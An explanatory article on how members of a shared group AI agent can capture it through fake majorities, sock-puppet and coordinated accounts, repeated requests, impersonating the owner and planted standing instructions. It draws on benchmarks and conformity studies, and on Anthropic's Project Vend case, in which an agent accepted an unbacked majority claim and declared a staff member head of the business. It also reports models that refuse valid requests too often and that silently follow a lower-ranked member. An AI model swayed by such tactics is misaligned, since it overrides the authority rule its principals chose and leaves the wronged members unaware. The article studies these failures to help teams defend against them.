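# How Members Can Capture a Shared AI Agent: Fake Majorities, Repeated Requests and Impersonation

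## What is a group AI agent, and what decides whom it obeys?

A group AI agent is a single AI system that, unlike an ordinary chatbot, takes instructions from several people and can act for them outside the conversation. It may use tools, data or money to pay for a booking, change a calendar or send an email. People put such agents in work channels, family group chats and community servers where most members have never met. An agent's principals are the people whose instructions it should give weight to. Its owner is the person who set it up and has administrative control of it.

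In November 2025, OpenAI began testing a mild form of group agent, group chats in ChatGPT. The news site Asianet Newsable reported that the pilot covered Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and that users could bring others into one ChatGPT window and call on the AI for tasks such as planning a holiday. In that example, the AI writes the plan and people carry it out. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, can carry out tasks itself, because its owner can connect it to files, email and other accounts. It also works in group spaces. realvco's *v2026.4.14*, third-party notes on an April 2026 release, lists changes for Discord, Microsoft Teams and Telegram. In such a space, several people may send messages to an agent that acts through one person's accounts.

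### Why members' wishes collide

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for what can go wrong when one person delegates a task to another whose interests differ. Even a group agent with no interests of its own faces a further difficulty, because its principals want different things and it cannot satisfy them all. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes these conflicts to differences in members' roles, their preferences and what they know or may know. In one of its test cases, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks the same agent to carry on and to post progress updates on his personal blog. Members can also disagree about whom the agent should tell. In another test case, an engineer asks about possible salary cuts, and the agent holds a salary database that only the HR director may see.

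The example used from here on is smaller. Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli are a team who share an agent that controls their travel budget and calendar. Ana set up the agent and owns it. The budget covers one trip this year. Ana, Ben and Chloe want to go to Lisbon, while Dev and Eli want to go to Oslo. Nobody is lying or has misunderstood anything, but the agent cannot book both trips, and a paid booking is expensive to undo.

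### Authority rules

An authority rule decides whose instruction the agent follows when members disagree. The simplest rule is owner only, where the agent takes orders from its owner, Ana, and treats everything else in the channel as information. Dev can point out that hotels in Oslo are cheaper in March, but he cannot order a booking. If Ana wants Lisbon, the team goes to Lisbon, even if the other four all want Oslo.

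Ranked roles replace the single owner with several levels of authority. A higher-ranked member's instruction overrides a conflicting one from a lower-ranked member, and a junior member's instruction stands unless someone senior contradicts it. Suppose Ana ranks first, Ben second, and the other three share the lowest rank. The answer is Lisbon again. But if Ana and Ben give no instruction and Chloe disagrees with Dev and Eli, the ranking can't settle the dispute because all three have the same rank. The team then needs another rule to break the tie.

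Two further rules depend on what people do in the channel, not on who they are. Under "invoker decides", the agent serves the invoker, the member whose message started the task. If Eli invokes it, the team goes to Oslo. Under the latest-instruction rule, the most recent instruction overrides earlier ones of equal rank. If the five members are equals and Eli writes after Ana, the team goes to Oslo unless Ana writes again before the agent pays.

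Majority and unanimity are both quota rules, under which the agent acts once a fixed number or share of members agree. With five members, a majority is a quota of three, and Lisbon has exactly three. Unanimity requires all five to agree, so the team books nothing. That outcome can favor one member over the others, because if Dev would rather stay at home than go to Lisbon, he benefits from a rule that lets him block the trip. With a quota of one, any member's request is enough. This works for harmless requests such as looking up a train time, but it doesn't work for the trip, because Lisbon and Oslo have both met the quota.

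The last rule is a lottery. The agent picks one member at random, with equal probability, and does what that member asks, so it chooses Lisbon with probability 3/5 and Oslo with probability 2/5. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. They take it seriously because, with a fixed list of members, nobody can gain by naming a trip he does not want.

A formula from Yang and colleagues helps to compare these rules. In simplified notation, the agent chooses the action $a$ that solves

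$$\max_{a \in F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, U_i(a)$$

where $N$ is the number of members, $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves member $i$, $w_i$ is the weight that member carries, and $F$ is the set of actions that hard constraints permit. Somebody outside the model has to supply the weights. Let each member's $U_i$ be 1 for the trip he or she prefers and 0 otherwise. Equal weights then give Lisbon a score of 3 and Oslo a score of 2, which is majority rule. Putting all the weight on Ana gives owner only, and moving all of it to whoever called, or whoever wrote last, gives the two rules that depend on conduct. For ranked roles the weights must fall so steeply that no number of juniors can outweigh one senior; Yang and colleagues treat this as a hard constraint. Unanimity sits in $F$ as well, since it removes any action to which a member objects.

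But adding up satisfaction can give a different result from counting votes. If Dev and Eli each valued Oslo at 2, the team would go to Oslo under equal weights, by four points to three. Members therefore have a reason to exaggerate when an agent weighs how much each of them cares. Yang and colleagues leave that kind of general weighing for later work and test only cases where a stated policy sets the priorities in advance.

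### Invocation rules

A separate invocation rule determines who may call the agent and whose permissions it then uses. An owner can reserve the agent for herself, list permitted callers, or open it to everyone in the channel. realvco describes a list-based check in which the software compares the sender with an allow-list when someone tries to sign in through Microsoft Teams.

The choice of permissions matters as much. Suppose Eli has no right to spend from the travel budget. If the agent acts with the invoker's permissions, his request for Oslo fails at the payment step, even if the agent accepts it. If the agent acts with Ana's permissions, the payment can go through unless the authority rule stops the agent from obeying Eli.

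The two kinds of rule can be combined in any way. The team could let anyone call the agent but have it follow only Ana, or let only Ana call it but have it follow the majority's choice. The two are easy to confuse, partly because under "invoker decides" the person who calls the agent is also the person it obeys. An allow-list adds to the confusion because it can seem like a complete policy, though it only settles who may speak to the agent and not what the agent should do when two people on the list want different trips.

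### When nobody has stated a rule

Many teams add an agent to a channel without settling any of this, which leaves the decisions to the model. Yang and colleagues argue that its training prepares it poorly for them. Developers train language models on conversations with a single user role, and they usually combine people's ratings of the answers into one reward score, as though one person were judging. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues evaluated had no separate role for each end user, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into one user role and label them with names. Messages from Ana and Eli would therefore carry different names but share a role that the model's training treats as one person.

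Yang and colleagues suggest that a model with no arbitration rule may favour assertive wording, roles that appear often, or whichever account of the situation is most prominent on the surface. They present this as a likely result of the training, separate from their measurements, which showed that leading models often failed to keep priorities stable even under an explicit policy. If they are right, this would serve Ana's team poorly, because Eli could gain influence simply by writing more often and sounding surer of himself.

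### What OpenAI and Anthropic lay down

The companies that train the models publish rules on whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, sets out a chain of command that gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System rules, which OpenAI supplies, come next, followed by instructions from developers, who build applications on the models, and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last and are defaults that even context can override. Text that a user quotes and the output of tools such as a web search have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. When instructions conflict, the one at the higher level takes priority, or the later one if both are at the same level. If a developer sets up a maths tutor to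 give only hints, a pupil who demands the full solution should still get a hint.

The purpose, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is to keep a fairly small set of rules that nobody downstream can override and to leave the rest to defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reasoned that models taking more consequential actions must understand intentions as well as instructions. It reorganised the text around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an updated chain of command now sits under the value of faithfulness to human intent, next to new guidance on reading context. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*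 and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

This ladder ranks kinds of party, so if all five people on Ana's team write as users, Ana's "Lisbon" and Eli's "Oslo" have equal authority, even if everyone knows the agent belongs to Ana. She outranks her colleagues only if she puts her authority rule where a developer's instructions go. The 2025 text also offers the team some protection. Under it, the model should ask for confirmation before a costly step when the origin of an instruction is unclear, and only "the original user or developer" can widen the limits on spending and action that they agreed at the start of a task. But in a shared channel, the original user is whoever opened the task, and that could be Eli.

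Mowshowitz notes that in the October revision, OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. This change may matter more to groups than to individuals. If every member of a team counts as a user, Eli might be able to waive a precaution that protects the other four.

Anthropic uses a similar set of roles. When it presented *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models, it named three kinds of principal, namely Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its platform, and end users. *Claude's Constitution* separates principals, whose instructions carry weight, from third parties, whose interests carry weight but whose instructions do not. This distinction is useful for a group agent. Under the owner-only rule, Dev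 has no say over the booking, but the agent should still consider that it falls on his daughter's birthday.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, except where errors are severe or where the lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". A shared agent with a budget seems to fit that exception. They also want Claude to respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without asking for reasons, so an operator can specify which users outrank others. With either company's models, Ana's practical option is to write an authority rule into the agent's set-up instructions before anyone disagrees.

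### Capture and honest persuasion

Capture means getting the agent to serve one member's wishes when the authority rule, applied honestly, would not. Applying a majority rule honestly means counting each real person once, under their own name. If Dev convinces Chloe that Oslo is the better trip, Oslo has three supporters and the agent books it without having been captured. Dev does capture the agent by opening two extra accounts to back Oslo, which then leads four to three although no one has changed their mind.

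Under a majority rule, a member who wants a different decision has to persuade the other members rather than the agent. If Dev argues so well that the agent books Oslo after the members voted three to two against it, he has captured the agent, even if everything he wrote was true.

It is sometimes unclear whether a member has captured the agent. If Dev and Eli openly agree to back each other, that is ordinary politics. If Dev secretly promises Chloe a favour for her vote, she is still a real member casting a real vote, so whether this is capture depends on whether the team meant its rule to count votes or sincere wishes. If the team has knowingly adopted the latest-instruction rule, Eli does nothing improper by writing last. He captures the agent only if the team relies on another rule and the agent follows the newest message anyway. If no one has stated a rule, Ana has no standard for showing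 that Eli did anything wrong.

A member who wants to capture a group agent can attack it in several ways. He can fake a majority with sock puppets, which are extra accounts he runs under other identities. Computer scientists call gaining influence in a system through many false identities a Sybil attack. He can reach the same number with coordinated accounts, which belong to different real people who have secretly agreed to act together. He can repeat a request that the agent has already refused, or hold it back until everyone else has spoken. He can make sure he is the one who calls the agent, so that it works from his description of the task and perhaps with permissions he lacks. He can pose as the owner. He can also use any of these methods to plant a standing instruction, which the agent keeps and applies later, including when it is serving Ana.

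## Can current models tell members apart and rank them?

An authority rule works only if the model applying it can identify the speaker, and in most chat software it must do so from the text alone. A language model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. The usual roles are system (the operator's set-up instructions), user, and assistant (the model's own replies).

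Yang and colleagues describe three layouts for such a list. The single-user layout has a system message, a user message and an assistant reply. The serialised layout, which existing interfaces use, keeps those three slots and labels members by name inside the user message. In the native layout, each member would have a separate role, so the format itself would distinguish Ana from Ben.

Sending members' messages separately doesn't necessarily help a model tell the members apart. Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and its interface merges consecutive user messages into one turn. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has an optional name field that tells the model which participant wrote a message, but a developer complained in a forum post, *Clarification on missing name field in Responses API*, that the company's newer interface had dropped it. Even where the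 field exists, it doesn't rank the participants. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group chat's administrators, moderators and ordinary members all share the single user role.

### Why training supplies no ranking

Single-user training doesn't fill this gap, as the formulas that Yang and colleagues give for its two standard stages make clear. The first stage, instruction tuning, adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make a reference reply more probable:

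$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reference reply and $y_t$ is its $t$-th word or word fragment. Each conversation has one correct reply, whoever took part in it. The second stage fits a reward score $r_\phi$ to pairs of replies in which a rater preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

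The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The score depends on the conversation and the reply, but not on who is judging. Suppose the five members of Ana's team compared a reply that books Lisbon with one that books Oslo, and three preferred Lisbon. The best fit sets $\sigma$ of the difference to 3/5, which puts Lisbon ahead by $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. The lead would be the same even if Ana, who owns the agent, were one of the two who preferred Oslo.

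A model trained this way can still follow a ranking that someone writes into the prompt, because the ranking is then part of $x$. How reliably it does so has to be tested.

### The conflicting-instructions test

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, around the weighted sum of members' satisfaction introduced earlier. In fuller notation, it reads

$$\max_{a \in F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, U_i(a;\, C_i, p_i)$$

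The additions are a persona $p_i$ for each member, which includes an authority level, and a private context $C_i$, such as a calendar that only that member can see. The agent also sees a shared context. Two hard constraints define the permitted actions $F$. Precedence means that a higher-ranked instruction overrides a conflicting lower-ranked one, and access control means that protected information goes only to people on its access list.

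The conflicting-instructions scenario is the most relevant to authority rules of the benchmark's three scenarios. The model receives every request and each user's authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for top executives. The prompt instructs it to prioritize the user with higher authority when requests conflict and to satisfy everyone otherwise. This is an easy version of the problem because the names and ranks are true and the rule is explicit.

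The scenario has two parts with separate data. In the selection part, which has 304 cases with two to ten users, the model decides which requests to keep in a queue and which to refuse. Its score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the requests it kept that belonged there) and recall $R$ (the share of the requests that belonged there that it kept):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the execution part, the model writes the response. Code checks it against the users' constraints, such as a required format, and execution accuracy is the share of constraints satisfied. A malformed or missing reply scores zero. This part includes 368 scenarios with conflicting requests and 187 with compatible ones.

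The revised version of the paper, from November 2026, covers 26 models. Ten of them show the spread, with all scores out of 100:

| Model | Selection F1 | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-IT | 83.8 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
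| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 |

The best models select almost perfectly when they are given the ranks, but newer models are not always better at it. OpenAI's scores fell from 94.5 for GPT-5.1 to 57.1 for GPT-5.2, then rose to 74.4 for GPT-5.4 and 96.9 for GPT-5.6-Sol. A team that upgraded its agent from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would have got a worse arbiter even with the same rules. Qwen3-4B-IT, which has only four billion parameters, selected better than GPT-5.4.

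F1 combines wrong refusals and wrong acceptances, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model obeyed the wrong person. Wrong refusals waste members' time, but only wrong acceptances are capture, because they can give a member something the rule denies him. GPT-5.2 kept only 46% of the requests it should have kept and found exactly the right set in 11% of cases, so much of its trouble was refusing too often.

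Execution accuracy falls for nearly every model when requests conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from 86 to 62 and GPT-OSS-120B from 64 to 50. The stronger models lose less. GPT-5.6-Sol drops from 94.2 to 86.8 and GLM-5.3 from 94.2 to 91.2.

Trouble with ranking members probably explains only part of the lower scores in conflict scenarios. As a control, Yang and colleagues gave each of four models a single user's request, with no other users in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 on requests from the compatible scenarios and 66.5 on requests from top-ranked users in the conflict scenarios. GPT-5.2 scored 86.4 and 77.7. Since there were no other users to confuse the models, the conflict scenarios seem to contain harder tasks. Removing the other users from the conflict scenarios raised accuracy by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, made no clear difference for GPT-5.2,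 and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A control experiment on the benchmark's meeting-scheduling scenario gives cleaner evidence that models struggle to tell people apart. Yang and colleagues kept every participant's constraints the same but had one organiser state them all. The same four models found a valid time 15 to 32 percentage points more often, so most of the difficulty seems to come from tracking several people who each speak for themselves.

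The problem probably gets worse when an agent has to remember a group over weeks. *GroupMemBench* (2026) notes that developers build and test agent memory almost exclusively for conversations with one user. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) reviews that benchmark and two others, and reports that general-purpose memory systems perform substantially worse in group or long-running conversations, where plain keyword search can sometimes match them. An agent that remembers "we agreed on Lisbon" but not who agreed cannot apply a majority rule.

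### Titles, registries and filters

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models follow the stated ranks or infer them from seniority. They put job titles next to the authority levels and reversed the usual order, so the most junior title carried the most authority. In 294 of the 368 conflict scenarios, an intern or another junior employee outranked everyone else. The prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task, not on job title.

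Two further experiments tested ways to help the model. In one, the researchers added to the prompt an authenticated registry of each user's identity, role and authority, and an explicit procedure for settling conflicts. In the other, they deleted every request from users below the top rank before the model could see it. They call this an oracle gate because it relies on already knowing whose requests should count. The table gives the change in execution accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

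| Model | Titles contradict ranks | Registry in the prompt | Lower ranks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −6.7 (−12.5 to −0.9) | −5.8 (−9.7 to −1.8) | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.5 (−5.1 to +6.1) | +3.4 (−0.8 to +7.6) | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.9 (−4.8 to +6.8) | −4.0 (−9.0 to +1.2) | +15.3 (+10.7 to +19.9) |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.1 (−5.8 to +6.3) | +7.3 (+2.1 to +12.5) | −5.2 (−11.1 to +0.7) |

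Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to rely partly on job titles even when the prompt tells it not to. The other three models show no such effect, but their intervals are too wide to rule out a loss of about five points. If Ana's team used a model that relies on titles, it might give a member with an impressive one more weight than the rule does.

The registry result is more worrying because a careful owner would write one. It clearly helped one model and clearly hurt another. Removing the lower-ranked requests gave GPT-4o-mini the largest gain in the table. Qwen3-30B appears to have done worse with them removed, though its interval just includes zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that a filter can also remove context the model needs for the task. For example, Dev has no authority over the trip, but his message may be the only one that gives the dates.

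### How models respond to social status

Status can also affect a model that hasn't been asked to rank anyone. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had language models talk to each other, one playing a superior and the other a subordinate. They used 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, with about ten pairs of detailed personas for each. They tested six models in conversations of up to 15 turns.

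In the persuasion test, one speaker tried to change the other's mind, starting from arguments in a dataset of human conversations. GPT-5 judged whether the attempt succeeded, and human annotators agreed with it about 83% of the time. Superiors succeeded more often than subordinates in all six models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, superiors persuaded their partner in 30.9% of conversations and subordinates in 25.0%. With GPT-5, the figures were 18.2% and 15.7%. In a second test, one speaker asked for something a model should refuse. GPT-4.1 complied with 9.8% of superiors' requests and 6.1% of subordinates', and GPT-5 with 7.4% and 5.2%.

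Larger models showed smaller gaps. The superior's advantage in persuasion was 6.1 points with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 1.6 with the 70-billion-parameter model. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini said the gap arises because models imitate the human conversations they learn from. The experiments fit that explanation, since further training on people's preferences left the gap about the same.

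The study is only indirect evidence about group agents, because a group agent keeps the same role whoever is talking to it. In the study, a subordinate always answered when a superior spoke first, so both roles changed together. The model may have deferred to rank, or it may have played a subordinate as someone who gives in easily. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites more direct evidence from Geng and colleagues, who found that a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influences models more than the system role does.

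Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by describing it to the models and telling them not to show it. With GPT-5, the gap in persuasion almost vanished, but the model was now rarely persuaded by anyone. Superiors succeeded in 1.8% of conversations and subordinates in 1.6%. This is welcome for harmful requests, where compliance fell to 0.3% for superiors and 0.2% for subordinates, but it is a poor result for a team that wants its agent to listen to good arguments from everyone. The instruction changed the smaller open models much less.

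### What a rule in the prompt is worth

If Ana writes her authority rule into the agent's set-up instructions, how much it protects her depends on details she may not control.

One difficulty is the number of ranks. Zhang and colleagues tagged conflicting instructions with up to 12 levels of privilege across 853 tasks, and the best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of them. This result isn't directly comparable to the scores near 97 on Muses-Bench, because the scoring is much stricter and a single violated instruction fails the whole task. Coding tasks have an average of six style instructions that the model must follow once conflicts are resolved. A model that followed each of them 87% of the time, independently, would follow all six only about 43% of the time. Even so, models scored as much as 24 points lower on coding tasks with twelve ranks and up to eleven conflicts than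 on those with six ranks and no conflicts.

Results also depend on how the ranks are written. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the coding tasks when Zhang and colleagues changed the notation from "1 is highest" to "the larger number wins". For five of six models, small changes to the numbers flipped the outcome of at least 8% of tasks, even though the order stayed the same. More reasoning helps at least some models. GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% on the coding tasks with reasoning switched off and 60.9% at the high setting.

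The layout of the conversation can also override the rule. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models the same conflicting instructions, varied only how they were delivered, and collected almost 1.9 million replies. One instruction was a user's line and the other was a saved note. When both were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. If conflicts between members work the same way, the choice of trip could depend on whether the chat software merges Ana's and Eli's messages, which neither of them can see.

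The same experiments cast doubt on whether models will reliably follow a rule placed in the set-up instructions. When an operator's line at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, the Qwen models followed it only 6% to 42% of the time, compared with 63% and 76% for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. These were mostly one-line instructions about matters such as formatting, and models might follow a carefully explained authority rule more often. But when Laddha and colleagues stated explicit priorities, no model kept even two levels in order in at least 95% of usable replies. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that picked a side flagged the conflict or hedged, so if the agent followed Eli over Ana, it would probably not tell her.

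Ordinary code can rank members instead of the model. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) wrapped four models in code that reads permissions and ranks from a stated policy and works out whose goals are binding. The code then has the model answer each user in a separate context and checks the answers before anyone sees them. On the 368 conflict scenarios from Muses-Bench, accuracy rose for every model, including from 87% to 97% for DeepSeek and from 31% to 78% for the GPT model.

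Better ranking can't account for all of this gain. The code also lists the constraints the model has broken and lets it try again, using the same kind of checks that later determine the score. The GPT model improved just as much on the compatible scenarios, which had no conflict to settle, going from 42% to 91%. Predictability is a stronger reason to use code, because a program that looks up Ana's rank gets the same answer however confidently Eli writes and wherever his message appears.

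But such a program still depends on an accurate list of members. If Dev has registered two extra accounts, the program will treat him as three people every time.

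## How can one member fake a majority?

Suppose Ana's team has adopted majority rule and Dev still wants Oslo. He can cast extra votes through sock puppets or coordinated accounts, or he can just tell the agent that people outside the channel agree with him. He needs phone numbers for the sock puppets and favours from other people for the coordinated accounts, but he needs nothing to back up the claim unless somebody checks it.

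### How many accounts he needs

Each sock puppet adds one vote for Dev's choice. If Lisbon leads by $d$ votes, Dev needs $d$ sock puppets to tie and $d+1$ to win. Here Lisbon leads by one, so he needs two to win.

Getting a real member to switch from Lisbon to Oslo closes the gap by two, because Lisbon loses a vote and Oslo gains one. Dev then needs only $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1$ people to switch, which here is just Chloe. Real outsiders whom he brings in close the gap by only one each, as sock puppets do.

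The size of the group hardly matters, because $d$ depends on the votes people cast. If 40 members of a 2,000-member community server vote and split 22 to 18, five sock puppets reverse the result. A running tally also helps the attacker, since he can read $d$ from it. If the agent hides the tally until voting closes, he has to guess how many accounts he needs.

All of this assumes that the agent counts the votes itself. If it accepts a member's report of how other people voted, that member can fake a majority without extra accounts.

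### The shop that elected a chief executive

Anthropic's staff showed how one member can fake a majority. In 2025 the company had an AI agent called Claudius, a modified version of Claude, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The company also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent titled chief executive, and held a vote on the manager's name.

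A staff member named Mihir suggested naming the chief executive "Big Dawg". Another claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius believed them. The same colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business. The people overseeing the project had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash, the agent they had chosen for it.

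The title carried some power. Cash set Claudius's sales targets and decided whether to grant its requests to treat customers leniently, so a customer who really held the title could have approved his own discounts.

One fault was the lack of a ballot. If Claudius had accepted votes only from each voter's own account, the claim about absent colleagues would have counted as one vote, whether or not it was true. Anthropic doesn't report how many people had backed other names, so it is unclear how large a lead the claim overcame.

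The other fault was that the question kept changing. People who liked "Big Dawg" as a name for a piece of software had not voted for "Big Mihir", and nobody had voted on whether Mihir should run the shop, but Claudius carried the support over from each question to the next. This could happen to Ana's team without anyone lying. Suppose three members vote for Lisbon, and Ben then proposes "Lisbon, but in the second week of August". If the agent counts the Lisbon votes as support for Ben's dates, it books a week that suits only him. To prevent this, the agent has to write down the question and the options before anyone votes, and start a new vote if an option changes.

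The staff were partly playing and partly testing, and Anthropic had added no special defences against such tricks. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training to be helpful. It also found that one of the most effective changes it made was forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as looking up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius apparently had no comparable procedure for elections.

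### Majorities that nobody counts

Most group chats never hold a vote. One person suggests Oslo, two others say it sounds lovely, and the agent starts looking at flights. This is an informal majority, in which the agent leans towards what most people seem to want, without a list of voters or a required number of votes.

Merely mentioning a majority can have this effect. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as writing only in English and writing only in French. It combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs and gave each instruction in a pair priority in turn, for 1,200 test cases. In the first experiment, the system message contained the priority instruction and the user message contained the conflicting one. The models obeyed the priority instruction in 10% to 46% of cases on average, although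 they followed 75% to 91% of the same instructions when there was no conflict.

For three of the models, the researchers then put both instructions in one user message and attached a social label to each. One came from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or one from a paper in *Nature* and the other from a personal blog, or one had the backing of 90% of surveyed experts and the other of a minority. The prompt did not explain which label should win. The score is

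$$\mathrm{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where $R_1$ is the share of replies that obeyed only the favoured instruction and $R_2$ the share that obeyed only its rival. The table gives it in per cent.

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
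| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Each instruction took each role equally often, so a model that ignored the labels would score about 50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with the intern more often than with the chief executive. Only the consensus label moved all three models in the expected direction. It also beat the system role by a wide margin, partly because the models favoured the user message, which also contained the task. Some of the consensus label's effect may come from the word "experts", and the three models date from 2024. Still, the result fits what happened in the shop, where one sentence about a majority had the effect of an actual majority.

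### How many voices it takes to move a model

In psychology, conformity means changing an answer to match a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a volunteer judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and volunteers often repeated that answer. Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models in place of the volunteers.

The early results are mostly of historical interest. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, had GPT-3.5 agents debate in groups of five, and found that any opinion with a supporter had some influence, even a minority one. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, showed models the answers of six peers who were all wrong. The largest models from five families gave up an average of 23.5% of their correct answers. Weng and colleagues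 also report that conformity falls as the majority shrinks, but their most striking figure, a drop in Llama 3 70B's error rate from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority went from six to three, measures distrust. The peers in that test had been wrong in earlier rounds and were now right, so the model made mistakes by rejecting the majority.

The best evidence on current models comes from Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled the blank 100 times, which showed which words it favoured. It then chose between its favourite and another word, with two filler options, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it liked less. If it chose that word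 $k_0$ times out of $N_0$ alone and $k_n$ times out of $N_n$ with $n$ others, the conformity shift is

$$\Delta_n = \frac{k_n}{N_n} - \frac{k_0}{N_0}$$

When the other word was one the model sometimes used, one participant shifted the model's word choice by 22 percentage points and ten shifted it by 49, with almost all of the increase reached by the fifth participant. When the model had never used the word, ten participants shifted its choice by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 if it was somewhat close, and zero if it was far away. The size of the shift varied considerably between models. With ten participants and a word the model already used, it was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

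If choosing a trip works like choosing a word, Dev gains most from his first few accounts and little from adding many more. Lisbon and Oslo are both sensible destinations, and the models followed the crowd most when both options were sensible. A crowd asking the agent to send the whole travel budget to Dev's bank account would probably fail. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a small group could instead lead a model to do this through a series of plausible steps, but they did not test it.

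### Dissent, labels and repetition

Unlike the participants in that experiment, Dev's accounts would face opposition from three people who want Lisbon. Whether their objections help depends on the model and on how the messages reach it.

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with juries of four, five and six other agents. The model gave way only to a unanimous jury when the jury's messages arrived in the user role. When they arrived in the assistant role or as tool output, three out of four, four out of five or four out of six was enough. A single objection from Ana might therefore keep the agent on Lisbon if everyone's messages arrive in the user role, but not if the agent reads the channel through a search tool. Dev would then need more than the two extra accounts that are enough to win a proper count. Two extra accounts would give Oslo four voices out of seven, or 57%, which is less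 than the three out of five that did not sway this model. Four would give it six out of nine, the same share as four out of six.

The majority's share of the group seems to matter more than its size. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agents conformed at a rate of 55% to 65% whether there were 10 or 40 of them, as long as the split stayed at 80 to 20. However, they had been instructed to share their thoughts while fitting in, so some of the conformity was requested.

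In other experiments, a dissenter did little to reduce conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the wrong answers of seven peers. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no group label, in 16.7% when the peers' label matched their own, and in 7.6% when it did not. In Asch's work with humans, one correct dissenter cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority shared the model's label and the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to the unlabelled majority, to 6.7%.

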